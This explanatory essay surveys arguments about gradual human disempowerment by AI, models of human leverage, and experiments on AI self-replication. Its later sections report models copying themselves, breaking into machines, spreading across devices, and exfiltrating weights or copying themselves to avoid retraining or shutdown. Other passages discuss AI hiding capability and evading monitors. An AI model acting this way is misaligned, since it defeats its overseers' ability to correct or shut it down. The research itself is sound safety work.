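Aligning an AI with its user means getting it to do what the user intends. Reliable alignment would largely prevent an AI from deliberately accumulating influence, because it would not pursue influence that its user did not want it to have. Kulveit and colleagues think drift could continue anyway. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a general reason: alignment does not always "compose", meaning that AI systems that are each aligned can still form a harmful collective. Christiano, by contrast, presented both parts of his story as what happens if people fail to align AI with their intentions.

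The obvious objection is that an aligned AI would warn people. If nearly everyone would dislike where society was heading, they could ask their AI systems how to avoid it and get excellent advice.

An AI advising the power company's managers on the company's interests would correctly recommend cutting the team, while an AI advising the regulator on the region's interests would correctly recommend keeping it. Alignment helps if the regulator asks the question, has the authority to act on the answer, and can withstand lobbying by companies whose own aligned AI systems are helping them argue the opposite. Better advice might also help rival companies or countries reach agreements they could not reach today, or it might help each of them bargain harder. Nobody yet has good evidence about which effect would be larger, and much of the disagreement over drift depends on the answer.

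Laws could require companies to keep human staff and fallbacks, but somebody has to enforce those laws. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that if an AI is the enforcer, people's safety depends on how much that AI cares about them. Human inspectors would avoid this problem as long as they can understand what they are inspecting.

Critics also question whether handing over decisions is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, that an aligned AI could decide better, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake. This is a fair point about any one decision. A patient loses nothing important by letting a better surgeon operate, and can choose a different surgeon next time. The drift argument, however, concerns cases in which people can no longer make that choice. *Thoughts on Gradual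 Disempowerment* also asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerge. In the power company example, they could have done so easily until the third decision.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. The critic guesses that some outcomes of this kind are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud put the probability of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100, according to the summary published with his interview. His figure covers more than drift, and both estimates are personal judgements, not calculations from data.

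### Can many AIs with different owners hold influence?

When an AI accumulates influence deliberately, the influence ends up with that AI or with several that share its goals. Influence that shifts without any AI seeking it could instead end up with many AI systems, with their owners, or with nobody.

The simplest answer is that influence would pass to the AI's owners. If a company's AI obeys it, the company gains whatever influence its workers and customers lose. The economist Roger Myerson (2026) raises a similar concern in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warning that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions. Some people would still be in charge, however, and they could switch the AI off if they were willing to accept the consequences.

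Ownership may not give much control when every owner faces the same competition. Suppose ten supermarket chains each use an AI to choose suppliers, and all ten AI systems stop buying from small farms because large ones are cheaper. Any chain could overrule its AI, but it would then have to charge more than its rivals. The small farms would disappear without any AI system having decided that they should, and no owner could save them alone.

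One way to test whether the AI systems hold influence in such a case is to imagine replacing all ten with equally capable models from other developers. If the new models also drop the small farms, price competition is determining the result, and it would be misleading to say the AI systems hold the influence. If the new models keep the small farms at the same cost, the old models' tendencies were affecting the result in a way no owner had chosen. The AI systems would then hold influence in a meaningful sense, even without wanting it or communicating with each other.

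AI systems with different owners may still behave alike. If thousands of separately owned agents all ran on the same model, they might share the same fault or bias and act in the same way, much as identical thermostats all turn on the heating when the temperature drops.

Automated systems can also produce a joint effect without sharing a model or a plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order, followed by selling from many firms' trading algorithms, cut US share values by almost $1 trillion, and prices rebounded within half an hour. Firms had been automating their trading for years by then. The algorithms could not have used their effect on the market to obtain anything, and they did nothing to stop people from changing the rules later.

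*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. AI could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Many unconnected AI systems could incapacitate people without dominating them. People can therefore lose influence that no AI gains, so "influence passes to AI" is sometimes the wrong description of drift.

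The supermarkets could replace any one AI within weeks, because competing models do the same job. Removing all such AI at once would be far harder, because nobody would remember how to choose suppliers without it. Drift mainly makes AI as a whole hard to remove, whereas an AI that sought influence would try to make itself hard to replace.

### Different warning signs

Deliberate accumulation of influence would show in the behaviour of particular AI systems, such as taking access that a task does not require, while drift would show in organisations' ordinary records. For example, a regulator could check how many people at a power company can still schedule generators by hand, when they last did so for a full day, and how many newcomers are in training. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track human influence across whole societies, including the share of the economy's income that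 still goes to people for their work.

These signs are easier to collect than evidence of an AI's motives, but harder to interpret. If a company has fewer and fewer trained schedulers, it might be becoming dangerously dependent on the AI, or it might have found a cheaper fallback. Running the company without the AI for a day would show which is true.

Both processes could produce the same falling numbers, so investigators would also need a way to tell them apart. They could ask the AI to plan its own replacement and have independent engineers check the plan. If the cause were drift alone, the AI should produce a sound plan that managers decline to pay for. An AI protecting its position would have reason to exaggerate the cost or leave out a step, but an AI that was bad at the task could also produce a poor plan. To help separate incompetence from self-protection, investigators could compare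 the plan with one the same AI wrote for replacing a competitor's system.

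## The view that AI will stay removable because it needs people and people will resist

Sceptics of both earlier views doubt that AI would become so entrenched. They expect people who lose jobs, money or influence to organise against the systems responsible. They also point out that AI needs power stations, chip factories and repairs, which all depend on human workers. Either this resistance or this dependence might keep AI removable, however useful it became.

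### Opposition and uneven adoption

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the case from social science in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out feedback in the other direction, such as job losses that provoke strikes and new laws. As a result, he writes, they depict a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

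Jedlička points to a long history of opposition to machines. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, tried to spoil AI training data, and used union bargaining to limit AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites.

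Opposition could also start before the AI that people fear exists. A prediction that AI will become impossible to remove could prevent that outcome if it frightens voters into demanding limits while limits are still easy to impose. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very powerful AI change how companies develop it or how governments control it.

He also expects AI to spread unevenly, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. This could help people keep AI removable, since countries that adopt it late can learn from others' mistakes and still have staff who can work without it. But a government that sees its neighbours growing faster may adopt AI quickly to catch up.

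Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider political resistance but expect it to weaken as AI spreads. He and they disagree about how strong resistance would be, and the historical cases do not settle this. Jedlička offers the cases as a guide to what might happen, and he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Some people would also resist removing AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", workers and companies whose livelihoods depend on AI, opposing a movement of "anti-AI radicals". Emotional attachment could add to the loyalists' numbers. He cites a 2026 study in which young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. He also cites reactance theory, which predicts that people resist when they think someone is taking away a freedom they value. Jedlička applies it to people who feel that AI restricts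 them, but it could apply equally to people whose AI companion the government wants to switch off.

### Slow adoption and human choice

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without being independent agents. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

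Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from people deciding to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A laboratory might double a model's accuracy in a month, but a hospital would still have to buy a product, train its staff and satisfy regulators before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge throughout, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

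*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when developers create it, so individuals, companies and governments have many opportunities to refuse it or set conditions. It also offers evidence that adoption is slower than it looks. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

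Slow adoption can speed up suddenly when a supplier makes the choice for its users. Millions of ChatGPT users had ignored the reasoning models for a year, but use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically between faster and slower models. Similarly, a utility might start using AI through a routine update to its existing software, without ever deciding to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would still apply if this happened, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, but a note added that they would be more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until" a break with the past occurs,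 and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still argued that nothing companies achieve in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, to set the pace.

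Even if they are right about the pace, slow adoption does not guarantee that people can reverse it. Electricity, which they use as a comparison, took decades to spread, and no modern city could now give it up. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that people should ask whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, rather than how fast it spreads. Slow adoption does give people time to build fallbacks and notice problems.

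People may not use that time well. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient over emergency restrictions on AI, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. They also don't want to keep everything that slows AI down. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers, and want to find out whether drug testing could be faster. Following their advice would remove some obstacles to AI, so society's ability to withdraw AI later would depend more on the resilience it had built.

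### Resistance after lock-in

The main reply to sceptics who expect people to resist is that resistance often comes too late. Organisations can become locked in to a technology because they have spent money on it, trained people to use it and arranged other things around it. Jedlička himself gives the example of railway gauges. A British law of 1846 settled a dispute over track width, and each mile of track laid afterwards made the decision harder to change. He also concedes that people may recognise some dangers only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

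Whether late resistance succeeds depends on how fast it grows compared with the cost of removing the AI. Suppose removal would cost a country 1% of its annual income today, and one percentage point more each year. Nobody notices any harm for five years. After that, the loss voters would accept to remove the AI rises from zero by three points a year. After eight years it reaches 9%, which matches the removal cost, so the country can remove the AI at nine times today's cost. If voters had noticed the harm after three years, they could have removed the AI after five years for 6%. But if the loss they would accept rises by only one point a year, it never reaches the removal cost.

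People can resist new uses of AI more easily than existing ones. A town that refuses to let AI run its waterworks gives up savings it has never had, but if it removes the AI after ten years, it may have to find operators, buy equipment and risk interrupting the supply. Jedlička's examples of strikes and protests are therefore most encouraging where people stop or delay the installation of AI.

### What AI needs from people

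The second part of the sceptics' case is that an AI would need people even if nobody resisted it. An essay by the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone at once would probably destroy itself too, because people run the power stations that supply its electricity and make and fit its replacement parts. The essay estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years, after which the AI would need new ones.

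Making those chips is especially difficult. Each step in the supply chain has only a few key companies, and the steps are spread across the world. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have struggled to copy these companies, so an AI could not expect to learn everything from manuals.

The same needs would limit an AI that became entrenched gradually. If it could not keep running after people died, it could not keep running through a long refusal to work for it either. But refusing might hurt people more than the AI. An engineer who wants the AI gone will probably still repair a damaged power line, because the line also serves a hospital and the engineer needs the wages. The AI's need for labour gives people power only if they can stop working for it without also depriving each other of that work, or if they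 are willing to bear the loss.

An AI might learn to do the work itself, but the AI Impacts essay argues that it would need to practise before relying on its new skills, and that people would notice. It is easier to see that an AI is making chips or maintaining its own power grid than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. Better robot hands would not be enough, since most people have excellent hands and still take years to learn a skilled trade. An AI could also try to persuade the workers it needs to cooperate, but there would be many of them, in many countries.

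But an AI could openly practise doing without people. If robots could maintain a data centre for less money than human technicians, its owner would buy them and might announce it publicly. People would see that AI needed them less and regard this as progress. The AI Impacts argument is stronger against secret preparation for independence than against open preparation that customers pay for.

### Could an AI live off existing equipment?

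Critics also think an AI could manage with much less than the modern economy. In a comment published with the AI Impacts essay, a reader complains that the essay overstates the obstacles because it leaves out creative attempts by an AI to overcome them.

Some critics offer a thought experiment in which everyone has died, but one AI as capable as a brilliant scientist is still running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each chip and panel together can run another copy of the AI. The robots also build simple new robots from scrap. Solar panels can work for about 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the robots kept them cool and free of dust.

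Today's factories use extremely complicated machines to make chips quickly and cheaply. An AI with decades to spare would not need to match them. It could draw the circuits with electron beams, which is much slower but requires simpler equipment. It could also keep going after the power grid collapsed, as long as its solar panels could work without the grid.

The result depends on how fast the equipment wears out. If the AI started with 10 million usable chips and 15% failed each year, roughly the rate implied by the chip lifetime in the AI Impacts essay, it would have about 390,000 left after 20 years. If 2% failed each year, it would have about 6.7 million. The number of robots could also fall, because robots built from scrap may be less precise than the ones that built them. If each robot produced an average of 1.1 working successors before it broke, 1,000 robots would become about 2,600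 after ten generations. If the average were 0.9, there would be about 350.

The thought experiment also assumes that a human-level AI can run on one chip. If it needed thousands of chips and a large cooling system, a few rooftop solar panels could not power it. The thought experiment's supporters have shown that an AI would not necessarily depend on people in the long term, but not that it could survive alone with today's equipment.

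Robots are improving. Carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz, have been testing humanoid robots on simple jobs such as handling parts, and researchers have used general-purpose language models to control simulated robots.

These tests leave out most of what an independent AI would need. Handling parts on a working production line is very different from finding out why the line has stopped. Simulated robots never wear out, and building another robot is a much larger job than any of the tested tasks. Small error rates also add up over a long repair. A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. If it can notice each failure and try once more, the chance rises to about 92%, but a second try won't help if the first one cracked the part.

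### A model of how people lose leverage

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines what happens as AI comes to depend less on people. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners, as when bees feed on flowers and pollinate them. Mohseni asks under what conditions people would be better off with AI than before it existed, even if the AI did not care about them.

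His model divides one unit of resources between people, who get a share x, and an AI, which gets the rest. People's well-being is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productively they use their resources. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their well-being was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. Suppose AI makes people three times as productive, so that s = 3. They can now reach 0.632 with one third of the resources. Mohseni calls this break-even share x_h.

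The AI's capability, κ, is the amount it produces from each unit of resources when people cooperate. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without them, from 0 if it could produce nothing alone to 1 if it would lose nothing. An AI that took all the resources and worked alone would produce κθ. If it left people a share x and they cooperated, it would produce κ(1 − x). An AI with no concern for people would therefore cooperate only if their share x were less than 1 − θ. People also need a minimum share, x̄, to keep their labour and institutions going.

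Mohseni's first theorem follows. Both sides can be better off than they would be without each other exactly when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If x̄ is 5% and x_h is one third, the limit is θ = 2/3. The table shows the most that people could get from the AI at different levels of independence.

| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share the AI would leave people | People's well-being compared with life before AI |
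|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 144% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 123% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 71% |
| 1 | Nothing | 0% |

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out of the calculation, so even an extremely capable AI would have a reason to cooperate if it could not function without people. A much weaker AI would lose that reason once it could manage alone. People would keep breaking even for longer if they were more productive. If AI made them ten times as productive, they would break even with a tenth of the resources, and the limit on θ would rise to 0.9.

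The table shows the best that people could get, and they might get much less. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it would leave them only what they would have if cooperation broke down or the minimum that kept them working, whichever was higher. Let δ be the fraction of their original well-being that people would lose in a breakdown. If δ is 0.5, people could end up half as well off as before AI, even if the AI could do nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values. Both sides could have gained in 62.3% of them, but the bargain they reached left both better off in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose and are not probabilities.

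This result matters for removal because δ closely resembles removal cost. As people come to rely on AI for food and electricity, they lose more in a breakdown, so their threat to stop working for it becomes less believable. People's bargaining position can therefore get worse even if AI needs them as much as before.

People would also have leverage if they could damage the AI's work. Let γ be the output the AI would lose if cooperation failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI might then accept a deal that leaves people better off than before AI if both x_h and x̄ are below 1 − θ + γ. If the AI were fully independent, people in the example would have to be able to destroy more than a third of its potential output. Mohseni expects γ to shrink, because a fixed amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more. But if people could reliably shut down every copy, the AI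 would get nothing if cooperation failed, so it would have reason to accept almost any deal.

Without either kind of leverage, people would have to rely on the AI caring about them. Mohseni measures this care by α, the weight the AI gives to human well-being compared with its own goal, from 0 to 1. For a fully independent AI with nearly all the bargaining power, the required weight is

α* = κ / (κ + u′(x_h)),

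where u′(x_h) is how much people would gain from slightly more resources at the break-even share. In the example this is about 1.10. The AI would need an α of at least 0.90 if κ were 10, and 0.99 if κ were 100. The exact values depend on the units in which the model measures each side's gains, but the requirement approaches 1 in any fixed units as long as more resources are always worth more to a more capable AI.

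That condition may not hold. An AI whose goal is to keep a railway running on time has little use for much more steel than the railway needs. In Mohseni's formula, the required α also stops rising if human productivity keeps pace with AI's capability. If s always equalled κ, for example, an α of about 0.73 would be enough however capable the AI became.

Another theorem concerns competition between AI variants. Some leave people a share x_a, while selfish variants keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch a selfish variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources, selfish variants spread when σq < x_a. For example, if x_a is one third and monitors take half of the resources, they must catch more than two thirds of selfish variants to stop the spread. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them will be selfish too. If well-behaved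 monitors catch 80% of cases and selfish monitors catch none, selfish variants would take over once they made up more than one sixth of the population.

Mohseni also shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have if bargaining failed. This qualifies the AI Impacts point about chip factories. A few chip companies and their engineers might have great leverage over an AI because nobody can replace them, but farm workers or data-centre cleaners in a hundred countries might have very little. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% who control what the AI depends on stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. Everyone else already needs an α of 0.81 to stay better off when θ is 0.5.

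People could try to stop AI development before they lost their leverage. Mohseni finds that stopping might waste benefits for both sides, because an AI that is becoming stronger cannot credibly promise to keep treating people well. Stopping in time also requires knowing how capable the AI is. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning AI could gain by hiding its ability, as long as hiding had few drawbacks and usually worked. He therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

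The model's pessimistic conclusion depends mainly on three unproven assumptions about the future: that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, that people will become less able to damage its interests, and that a breakdown will hurt people more. Sceptics can reject any of these, for instance by arguing that new jobs only people can do might keep appearing. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing from a breakdown if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything they had. But he argues that this is unlikely if the AI's goals are unlimited, since it could outbid people for land, energy and materials without starting a war.

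He also considers lasting partnerships between very unequal partners in nature and farming. They usually lasted because the stronger partner still needed the weaker one or controlled its reproduction. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can vote, strike and switch off machines.

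### Would legal rights keep AI cooperative?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a different basis for cooperation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), as Mohseni describes it, they argue that giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property would allow repeated trade that benefits both sides. An AI that expected people to honour their agreements would then risk losing the benefits of that trade if it attacked people.

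An AI that gains from trading with people could lose its reason to keep trading as it comes to need them less. Suppose trade is worth 10 units a year to an AI that values each year at 90% of the year before. Trading for ever is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100 units. If the AI could gain 60 units by breaking its agreements and seizing what it wanted, it would do better to keep trading. But if it learned to make most of what it used to buy, so that trade was worth only 4 units a year, or 40 in total, it would do better to seize.

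Mohseni makes this objection more generally, arguing that the gains from trade disappear as AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans". Their proposal is therefore strongest for the period when AI can cause serious harm but still depends on human work. Mohseni's results suggest that people should make any binding agreements during that period, while they still have leverage.

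Legal rights could also make AI harder to remove. An AI that owned its chips and had long contracts with power companies could ask a court to protect its property and contracts, and its customers might support it. Rights might give it less reason to resist people by force but more lawful ways to keep operating. People who wanted to keep the option of removal would have to write it into their agreements with the AI from the start, and the AI might then value those agreements less.

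### How to tell that AI needs people less

Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. The following examples suggest what investigators could look for.

| What AI needs | Sign that it still needs people | Sign that the need is ending |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs in data centres | Technicians regularly replace failed parts | A large data centre runs for years without anyone entering it |
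| Electricity | Human crews repair lines and generators | Robots restore supply after a storm without human guidance |
| Chips | New factories rely on experienced engineers | An AI starts up a new factory without them |
| Robots | People make the motors, hands and sensors | Robots make every part of their successors |

The proportion of tasks that AI can do would be a misleading measure of its independence from people. An AI might do 99% of the work of running a power station and still depend completely on people if only they could replace a burnt-out transformer. Its independence would then stay close to zero for years and rise suddenly when robots became able to do the last essential jobs. A data centre with its own generators also depends on people if only they can service the generators.

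A more direct test would be to keep all human workers out of a facility and measure how much it still produces. A week-long test would reveal little, because most parts last longer than that. Even a successful year-long test would not show that an AI could replace its chips, which take several years to wear out. Investigators should also count the spare parts that arrive from outside, since a data centre with no human staff may still depend on thousands of factory workers elsewhere.

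## Can an AI copy itself and keep running outside its owner's control?

An AI may need people to make its chips and repair its power lines, but not its owner in particular. If it could run on other people's machines, it might keep running after its owner retired it.

Most copies of an AI exist because its owner wants them, and the owner can stop them. Unauthorised copies run on machines whose owners never agreed to host them. A person might release such a copy on purpose, as criminals release computer viruses, or an AI might make one without being asked. Downloaded copies of open-weight models fall in between, because each user controls only their own copy.

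### Copies an owner chooses to run

Training a large model takes far more computation than running it for a day, so a company that has just trained one has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes.

He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do any job a person can do remotely. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that each running copy would need about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for

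10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that is about 300 million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky called this a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. Chips that did the 10³⁰ operations in three months could run about 1.3 billion copies, while chips that took two years could run about 160 million. The computing power needed to run each copy matters just as much. Cotra's central estimate of it was about ten times higher than the figure Karnofsky used, but he wrote that using all her central estimates would have given him more copies.

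Karnofsky's assumptions can now be checked against real models. Nolan reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) that some of the largest may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. As a rule of thumb, a model does about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) it writes. At 10 tokens a second, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need 10¹⁴ operations a second, which matches Karnofsky's figure.

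Many newer models need less computation per token because they use only some of their parameters for each one. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters. But models that reason at length write many more tokens per task, so the same chips complete fewer tasks. AI has also developed more gradually than in Karnofsky's simplified example, and companies have added instances as demand has grown.

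Karnofsky's estimate helps explain how an AI could become very widely used, but not how it could escape its owner. One set of weights loaded in a data centre can serve many users at once, so a company running 300 million instances would have far fewer than 300 million copies of the weights to delete. Karnofsky recognised that AIs working against people would need somewhere safe from shutdown. He suggested that they might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or deceive a company about what its own servers were doing.

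### Early tests of replication

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that an agent using a Qwen2.5 model had copied itself in nine of ten trials, and one using Meta's Llama 3.1 had done so in five of ten. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They ran ten trials with each model, and 11 of the models succeeded.

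A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was running on the target machine and answering requests. The copy also needed the same functions as the original and had to be able to keep running without it. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

Pan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models because a copied agent that used a private model would still have to contact the company's server. If the company switched off that server, the original and the copy would both stop. An agent can therefore act on outside systems, as in the 2026 security tests, without being able to keep running after its owner shuts it down.

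The test removed several obstacles to replication. The agent already had access to the target, a simulated machine on a server in the researchers' laboratory. The researchers told it to replicate, and nobody tried to stop it. The results show that some models could install themselves on another machine, which is a substantial technical job. They don't show that the models could obtain a machine or keep it.

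In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AISI introduced RepliBench, which covers more of the problem by dividing it into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks include obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing copies on new hardware and keeping them there for long periods. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of replication, although the models completed many of the tasks and were improving quickly.

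Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, as Air, Volkov and colleagues note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. A model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An AI trying to escape might not get ten attempts, because a failure could alert people.

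RepliBench also scored each stage separately, and completing a single stage is easier than completing all of them in sequence. A model that completed each of four stages 80% of the time would complete all four in a row only 41% of the time.

### Breaking into a machine and copying to it

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a harder test in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a vulnerable machine before installing a working model on it. The table gives results for the first target.

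| Model directing the attack | Weights it copied | Successes, excluding refusals | Success rate, including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
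| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |

The rates that exclude refusals are more relevant to criminal use, because criminals can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. The GPT and Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model. Their results show how well a strong agent can spread another model, but not whether the agent itself could escape from its developer. Even so, the improvement was fast, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 nine months later, in February 2026.

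In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

When Air and colleagues repeated the process with the largest Qwen model, later copies were less reliable. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. Copies could still spread at a 6% success rate if each could keep trying. Twenty independent attempts would give a copy a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures.

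Air and colleagues gave their agents a lot of help. They designed each target with one simple weakness and no defensive software, and told the agent where to find it. Each target also had the expensive chips the model needed. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines with suitable chips that an agent could both reach and break into, but they did not test this.

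CleverHans, an academic research group, built another prototype in 2026. It used an open-weight model that fits on one graphics chip, and spread through an isolated virtual network of Linux, Windows and internet-connected household devices. The network had weaknesses common in companies. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* contrasts it with older worms, programs that copy themselves between computers by following fixed instructions. Repairing one weakness may stop an older worm, but an AI worm might look for another weakness.

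### Copying to cheap household devices

Few machines have powerful AI chips, and their owners have good reason to watch them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 12 October 2026) examines whether an AI could use cheap household devices instead.

In one experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters set up a working AI on 8 of 9 types of hardware. To replicate, however, a model must also reach the next device.

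Zhou and Freeman also tested whether very cheap devices could run a larger model. They bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them, and divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. An agent that needed to write 100,000 tokens for a task would take about three days at that speed.

One test of full replication used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. An agent had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

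Every target had an entry point that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treated the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model directing the copying stayed on a separate server throughout. Switching off that server would have stopped the process.

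Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, which had explicit instructions to spread. Nolan reports that he called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Kurtzer was right that no AI had replicated across real household devices, but Zhou and Freeman had claimed only that small models might be months away from doing so. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

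The researchers forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on the eight-machine test by the end of 2026 if the models kept improving at their historical rate. Repeating the test with newer small models would check this forecast, but not whether those models could cope with password-protected devices.

Small models might also improve without new training. When they left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

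### Would an AI copy itself without being told to?

In most of these tests, researchers told the AI to replicate, so the results measure its ability rather than its inclination. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent doing unrelated work learned that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases show that the behaviour is possible, but give little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

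Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. By contrast, AISI saw no models spontaneously try to copy themselves in its evaluations, although the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

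This evidence suggests that particular circumstances can trigger copying, but not that current models have a lasting desire to spread. An AI could spread without such a desire if a person instructed it to. A criminal who released a self-copying agent to steal money might later be unable to recall it, even if the agent had no other goal.

### The October 2026 evidence review

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI hard to control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability, and was likely to apply outside the laboratory.

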